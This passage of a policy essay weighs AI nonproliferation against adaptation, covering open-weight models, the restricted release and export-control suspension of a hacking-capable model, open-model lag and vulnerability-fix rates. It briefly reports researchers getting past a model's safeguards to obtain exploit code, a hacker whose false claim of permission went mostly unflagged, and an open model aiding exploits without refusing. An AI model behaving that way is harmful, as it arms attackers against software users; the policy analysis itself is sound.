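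Adaptation is also hard to administer. Kapoor and Narayanan explain that it needs legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, and they doubt the American government is good at any of this. Restricting a few AI companies is easier to organise, which is part of its appeal. But a half-finished programme to secure hospitals still protects the hospitals it has reached, whereas a ban can fail everywhere if anyone publishes one set of model weights.

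The dispute is sharpest over open-weight models. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, in April 2026, some people argued that an open equivalent would appear before the world's digital infrastructure was ready. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* objects that this reasoning bases one broad policy on many unknowns, and that the policy could leave defenders less prepared. Both sides want defenders to be ready in time, but they disagree about whether restricting open models would help.

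### What Toner's argument leaves out

Toner's argument covers only misuse. She finds several of the proposals in *Superintelligence Strategy* promising for frontier targets. Export controls may be a reasonable way to limit who can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands of chips, even if they are hopeless against someone with eight chips in a basement. Features built into chips might one day help the United States and China verify an agreement on advanced AI.

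Toner also excludes the danger of losing control of AI systems from her argument. Societies have long experience of adapting to criminals' use of new tools, but none of adapting to machines more capable than people. Someone who supports nonproliferation mainly because they fear such machines therefore needn't disagree with her.

In Toner's experience, many supporters are in that position. They talk publicly about terrorists because the threat sounds more respectable than a machine takeover, but privately they expect AI to advance so fast that controls would be needed only briefly. They want to delay open releases by a year or two, protect American models from Chinese theft and give defenders a head start. Toner supports much of this, but she thinks these people damage their case when they appear to call for permanent surveillance.

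### Ball's case against control

In a 2024 Hyperdimensional essay on decentralised training, Ball urges policymakers to treat AI as "a discovery about nature, or a fact about the world". A government can order a company to change or withdraw a product, but it cannot withdraw a discovery that anyone who understands it can use. Ball concludes that officials should assume by default that they do not control AI, and build the institutions they need to keep order in a world that has it.

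Ball compares attempts at control to the War on Drugs. He predicts that prohibition would push developers out of sight, and that a government that tried to increase its control would end up with less. The comparison applies mainly to bans, since disclosure rules give companies little reason to hide. It is also stronger when the banned activity is cheap. People can produce some drugs cheaply in small, hidden places, while training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips and a great deal of electricity, which makes it poorly suited to a black market. But training a model to a level of ability that others have already reached keeps getting cheaper, so the comparison fits better each year. In effect, Ball's prediction depends on Toner's premise about falling costs.

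Ball expanded on the drawbacks of control in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast about global problems. He said that guarding against AI systems that escape human control could require governments to treat compute like uranium, monitoring all of it and licensing who may buy it. He could not see how this would work as compute became more efficient. He also thought it would restrict people's freedom to use computers and bring far more surveillance of private life.

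Ball has two further worries, both about power. He entered the field to defend open-source AI because he feared that a few enormously rich companies would otherwise hold most of the power. He also worries that interest groups would capture a new AI regulator, so that an office set up to prevent pandemics might end up protecting teachers or therapists from competition. However, he is not certain about open models, and said in the same interview that perhaps "open source is actually terrible".

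### Biology as a physical barrier

Ball's other argument is that software alone cannot make a weapon. He made it in a 2024 newsletter post, "AI Biorisk: A Dose of Reality", which the Alexander Hamilton Institute, on whose board he sat, summarised on its website. He wrote that limiting the spread of knowledge and software is "fiendishly difficult", and that it might be better to focus on the physical side of weapons development, including special equipment and experiments. AI might speed up that work, but he thought it "far from clear that it can radically simplify the process" for untrained people.

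Other researchers support the premise. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* observes that AI could help with design, but that a weapons programme still has to test its work repeatedly in the real world, which is a significant bottleneck. It also stresses tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and rarely write down. Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar point and draw the same policy conclusion, that governments can act on materials and equipment without controlling AI.

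The premise covers only beginners, though, and other people might also attempt an attack. In a separate interview with 80,000 Hours, the biosecurity specialist Richard Moulange said he was deeply concerned that AI could help even a state such as Russia build something worse than anything seen so far. The difficulty of laboratory work would not stop a government, which already has laboratories and trained staff, or a skilled scientist with access to a good laboratory. Their main obstacle may be missing knowledge, which AI might supply.

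The physical barrier could also fall over time, because an AI system that can diagnose a failed experiment would supply some of the practical skill a beginner lacks. Ball's argument therefore supports screening DNA orders and tracking equipment more than complacency about AI models. He seems to agree, since in the 2025 interview he called catastrophic misuse an obviously real threat and described a plan with several layers.

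Developers would put safeguards on their models, monitor how people use them and contact law enforcement quickly when something looked wrong. Liability would encourage developers to do this, although Ball concedes that it works poorly once the possible damage exceeds a company's value. Companies that make synthetic DNA would screen orders and verify customers. Cloud companies would run know-your-customer checks to keep terrorists from renting large amounts of compute. If these measures failed, constant monitoring for new pathogens, cleaner indoor air and rapid vaccine production would limit the damage.

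Ball accepts that people could evade any one of these layers. For example, buyers might split a suspicious DNA order among several suppliers, much as a developer can split a training run among data centres. He said that in government, people looked for a series of solutions that each work 95% of the time, because none works every time. Hendrycks and colleagues use almost the same reasoning, but Ball refuses to add a layer that would reliably stop a malicious person from building and releasing an open model, because he thinks it would require massive government intrusion into private life.

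Ball expects most open-source developers to adopt reasonable safety practices if these cost little and barely affect performance. That would reduce the number of dangerous models, but it would not protect against the one developer who refuses, since everyone else can copy that developer's model. He leaves that case to intelligence agencies and to the biological defences.

### Where Toner and Ball differ

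The two agree on many practical measures. Both support DNA screening and better detection of outbreaks, and both reject trying to keep dangerous models from everyone forever. They differ mainly on delay and on what else could go wrong.

| Question | Hendrycks and colleagues | Toner | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should happen to open-weight models with dangerous abilities? | An international ban above a set level | Delays are useful while defences catch up | Encourage safety practices; unsure about the long run |
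| What can controls on chips achieve? | They substantially limit rogue actors | They may limit who reaches the frontier, but cannot stop small users | Identity checks can keep terrorists from renting large amounts |
| Who should do most of the work? | Governments and AI companies | Governments, companies and many local bodies | Companies, insurers and private overseers, with some government rules |
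| How likely are AI systems to escape control? | A serious threat to national security | More worrying than misuse, because adaptation may fail | Unlikely, though not impossible |

Toner would accept a restriction if it gained a useful year, but would object to the same restriction if it became permanent. Ball's argument depends less on time than on what governments can do without becoming oppressive, so an extra year matters less to him if officials need intrusive powers to get it.

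Toner and Ball are closer on preparation than this implies. Ball said in 2025 that democratic governments should usually react to problems instead of anticipating them, but he made an exception for threats that are already well understood, including those in biosecurity and cybersecurity. His model is the work on new encryption standards before anyone has a quantum computer able to break the old ones. This is essentially Toner's adaptation buffer, though Ball doesn't use the term.

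Ball's views shifted considerably between 2024 and 2025. He opposed SB 1047, partly because he was unsure about the catastrophic risks it addressed. About a month after the bill's last amendments, OpenAI released o1, and its reasoning ability convinced him that highly capable systems were coming soon. He later supported SB 53, although he still disliked its compute threshold. In 2024 he called identity checks for data centre customers sensible in principle but easy to evade by dividing a training run. By 2025 he included them among the measures he expected to be useful in many possible futures.

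It is less clear whether he has moved further by late 2026. MindStudio's *Dean Ball on Claude Mythos*, a post on a software company's blog, quotes his reaction when the White House blocked Anthropic from giving more customers access to Mythos. He called it "a licensing regime — informal, highly improvised, but a licensing regime nonetheless". The remark describes what the government had done and does not endorse nonproliferation. But it fits poorly with his 2024 assumption that governments do not control AI by default, because officials held back a model, at least for a time, without passing a law.

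## How long restricted access holds

Toner accepts restrictions that gain time for defenders, so her argument depends partly on how much time they gain. She calls the time between foreseeing a dangerous ability and its becoming widely available the "adaptation buffer". When she wrote in 2025, this buffer was mostly theoretical. Anthropic provided a real case in April 2026, when it announced a model that was exceptionally good at hacking and let only selected organisations use it.

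### Project Glasswing

Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model whose programming skill also makes it good at finding vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker can use) and writing exploits (code that uses them). Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives three examples. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that let anyone crash a machine by connecting to it. It found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. It also combined several flaws in Linux to go from an ordinary user account to complete control of the machine. Developers have since fixed all of these flaws.

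On 7 April Anthropic made the model available to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software before others had a similar model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

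In its May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company reported that the partners had already found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Most of these are the participants' own counts, but reviewers, almost all from independent security firms, examined 1,752 open-source findings that the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real flaws and 62.4% as serious ones.

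At first, outsiders could verify little of this. VulnCheck, a security company, noted that Anthropic claimed 88 published advisories but listed only 27 fixed flaws in its public ledger. The ledger also omitted the one flaw that Anthropic had identified by public reference number in April. By November, the ledger included that flaw and about a hundred others.

Anthropic widened access quickly. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. A week earlier, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) had said that no developer yet had safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release of Mythos-level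 abilities. Anthropic partly avoided this problem by accepting imprecise classifiers that also block many harmless requests.

The public therefore waited 63 days for a model of this class. Since then, classifiers and checks on who gets the unrestricted version have been the main restrictions on its hacking abilities. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows that the newest version, from November, is still available only to vetted organisations. Security teams can apply for one of three levels of access.

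### Who suspended Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 became public, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement applied in every country and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the company had about 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone worldwide.

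Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around the safeguards. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. But Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control office (BIS), told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk, S&P Global (2026) reported.

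Anthropic then ran the same tests on other models. Several less capable ones, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, found the same vulnerabilities and produced the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But if it is right, the order blocked a product used around the world to contain an ability already available in a model that anyone could download. In a letter to the department, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress asked whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability.

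The order took the form of an "is informed" letter, by which BIS privately tells one company that it needs a licence. Just Security explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly for exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds in this one:

- A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
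- A BIS regulation allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

Both grounds are doubtful here. The second concerns particular countries, but the order covered foreigners from every country. Using a model also may not count as an export. A person who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer, not the model's weights or code, and three BIS opinions from 2009 to 2014 treated similar remote use of software as outside the export rules. The government might reply that a foreign laboratory could copy the model's abilities by training on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with compiled software, from which a skilled engineer can slowly reconstruct the source code. Export rules do not treat giving compiled software to a foreigner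 in the United States as an export, so the possibility of copying a model seems a weak reason to treat access to it as an export.

A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but the department lifted the controls a week later. By then it had allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks ordinary programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models.

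The suspension showed that officials can stop the use of a hosted model within hours, which they could never do with an open-weight model. It also showed that a simple rule can be hard to apply, since Anthropic knew which models the order covered but not which of its users were foreign.

In the same month, OpenAI initially offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to partners approved by the administration, at the government's request, Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. OpenAI described this trusted-access arrangement as a short-term step. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had no objection to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

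An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary process in which developers can show the government a model up to 30 days before release and agree on trusted partners. Kessler's testimony makes the process sound less voluntary, because he said companies now knew that BIS had tools to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow it.

### How far behind open-weight models are

A common way to measure how far an open-weight model lags behind closed models is to count the time between its release and the earliest date on which any closed model had scored at least as well. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied this method to a general index of AI performance in June and found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, matched GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier.

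This method finds when the ability that open developers have just matched first appeared, so it does not predict when they will match the best current model. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index when Fable 5 scored 60, and the 3.4-month figure does not show how long closing that gap would take.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports, in a finding dated 29 May, that open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026 on Epoch AI's own index, which combines many tests. On a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, they were about seven months behind. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the average overall lag at three months.

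The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the lag on hacking alone, using separate tasks and simulated computer networks. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025, so it seems to have shrunk for hacking while growing slightly on Epoch AI's general index. Both trends could be real, because the two measures use different tests.

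The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and finds that public tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two. A four-month lag on public tests could be nearly eight months in practice. But outside companies often run the open models in such comparisons, and if they run them badly, the models look weaker than they are.

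It is not clear that an open model matched Mythos Preview within four to seven months of its announcement, a window that ran from 7 August to 7 November 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a newer joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, in which Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 at hacking but fell well short of the leading American models. One task was to write exploits for 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 helped with exploits and attacks without refusing. The leading models had improved since April, so trailing them does not prove that Kimi K3 was behind Mythos Preview.

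Competitors with closed models caught up sooner. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was publicly available by June, became the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. A company gains little time by restricting a model if a competitor releases a similar one with weaker safeguards.

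Running an open equivalent would still take far more hardware than a laptop. Nathan Lambert, the AI researcher who writes Interconnects, guesses that a model of this kind might have 8 trillion parameters, in which case running it would take around 100 H100 chips and cost about $10,000 a day. He stresses that these figures are rough.

Older abilities are already much easier to run at home. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a hacker of limited skill who used two closed models from late 2025 to break into at least 14 companies. Uren thought the hacker could have done the same by June 2026 with Qwen 3.6, an open model that people can run on their own machines. This implies a lag of about seven months, based on his judgement rather than a test. In November Willison (2026) ran a newer Qwen model on a laptop. It has 27 billion parameters, about 1/300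 of Lambert's guess for Mythos Preview, so neither example suggests that a home computer can run a model as capable as Mythos Preview.

### What defenders can do in four to seven months

Four months is enough time to fix a single software flaw and for users to install the fix. Anthropic reports that developers take two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw that Mythos Preview has found. By convention, the finder then waits about 45 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the fix. Together these take about 59 days, half of the four-month lag. The two-week average is probably too low, because Anthropic calculated it when most of the flaws it had reported were still unfixed.

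The main difficulty is the number of flaws. Anthropic publishes a running count for open-source software. Coopersmith (2026) copied the count in May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

| Date | Flaws reported to developers | Known to be fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2026 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
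| 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

Developers fixed 532 flaws in those 164 days, or about 3.2 a day. At that pace they would fix roughly 400 in four months and 690 in seven. Clearing the 4,458 that remained in November would take almost four years, even if Anthropic reported no new flaws. Tens of thousands more possible flaws still needed review.

These figures make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some are false alarms, and many of the reports were recent. Independent firms had confirmed the other 1,862, but even if all 629 fixes were for flaws in that group, developers would have fixed only about a third of them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that some earlier totals included duplicates, which the company removed before the November count. The figures can also understate the problem, because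 a fix counts as soon as developers release it, whether or not anyone has installed it.

Open-source projects often depend on volunteers, and some have asked Anthropic to report vulnerabilities more slowly. Companies that repair their own code can move much faster. Anthropic's business customers used a weaker public model to fix over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Restricting access for more months would therefore help a bank or a browser maker more than an overloaded volunteer, who needs paid help as well as time.

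Biological defences take longer. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first fully tested vaccines that December. Eleven months was very fast for a vaccine but still longer than a seven-month lag, and producing enough doses for most people took longer again. Governments have since backed a target of 100 days, which would fit within four months if met.

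Vaccine developers also cannot start until they know the pathogen, so before an attack governments can use the time only for the kind of general preparation that Toner recommends. A lag of four to seven months might be enough to buy masks but not to build vaccine factories. If the danger is as foreseeable as Toner thinks, governments can start preparing before the first capable model exists. For biology, that early start matters more than a few extra months of restricted access.

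### Evidence from novices in a laboratory

How urgent those preparations are depends on whether AI models can help untrained people do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested this in a randomised trial of 153 novices. One group could use AI models, and the other could use only the internet. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that resemble the steps needed to produce a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group.

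This supports Ball's argument that physical skill is a barrier. But the percentages represent about four people in one group and five in the other. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better. So the trial found no sign that AI helped novices finish the sequence, but it could not rule out that AI nearly doubled their success rate.

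The trial also tested models from mid-2025, which were about 18 months old by December 2026. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models now outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and diagnosing failed experiments. But advice that scores well in a test may still be useless to someone who cannot carry it out, so the trial would need to be repeated with newer models.

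Trials like this are slow compared with the adaptation buffer. About eight months passed between mid-2025 and publication in February 2026. If open models lag by four to seven months, they would probably have matched the tested models in general ability before the results were published. A government that waited for such a trial before restricting a model would usually act too late.

### Whether the delay was worth it

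Uren thinks the debate over access to Mythos is already moot. Open models are good enough for ordinary hacking and their safeguards are easy to remove, so he calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He also doubts that closed models' safeguards achieve much. In his example, a hacker claimed to have permission for the attacks, and in more than 1,000 sessions GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Claude Opus 4.5 flagged nine.

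Uren's evidence is strong for ordinary hacking but weaker for Mythos Preview, whose unusual skill is finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws. He notes that one open model he discusses was worse at this than closed models of the same period.

Lambert gives more weight to the delay. He considers it a blessing that open models take 6 to 18 months to reproduce a closed model's abilities, and he expects the cost of running a very large model to limit the number of attackers further. He admits that open models may keep up better in hacking than in other areas, because programming skills can be learned largely from public code. Running costs of $10,000 a day would stop most amateurs but not a successful criminal group or a government. Those costs also seem likely to fall, since Anthropic's November model costs about a third as much per token as Mythos Preview did.

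Anthropic's main defence of the restriction is that it gave the most important defenders a head start. If a flaw in Firefox or OpenBSD is fixed before a similar model spreads, later attackers cannot exploit it on updated machines. Fixing even a small share of flaws can improve security substantially if that share includes the most dangerous ones in the most widely used software, but the public counts do not show whether it does. Lambert has called for independent measurement of how much Project Glasswing improved security, which would be better evidence than the number of flaws found.

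Toner's essay predates Mythos Preview, but Project Glasswing closely follows her advice to delay wide access and use the best models for defense first. The suspension of Fable 5 fits that advice less well, because the order also cut off Anthropic's partners from Mythos 5. For two weeks, the people who were meant to use the delay went without a defensive tool.

Ball's remark about an improvised licensing regime was more about the government's power than the time gained. The June order was more formal than the intervention he described, but it also had no public criteria. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) raises the same concern about concentrated power. It argues that restricted access lets a few companies and agencies decide who benefits from AI, and may push other countries towards Chinese models.

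Stimson concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of this kind. Its stronger objection is that Washington has not used the time well. The Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's budget for 2027, while volunteers were asking Anthropic to send them fewer reports.
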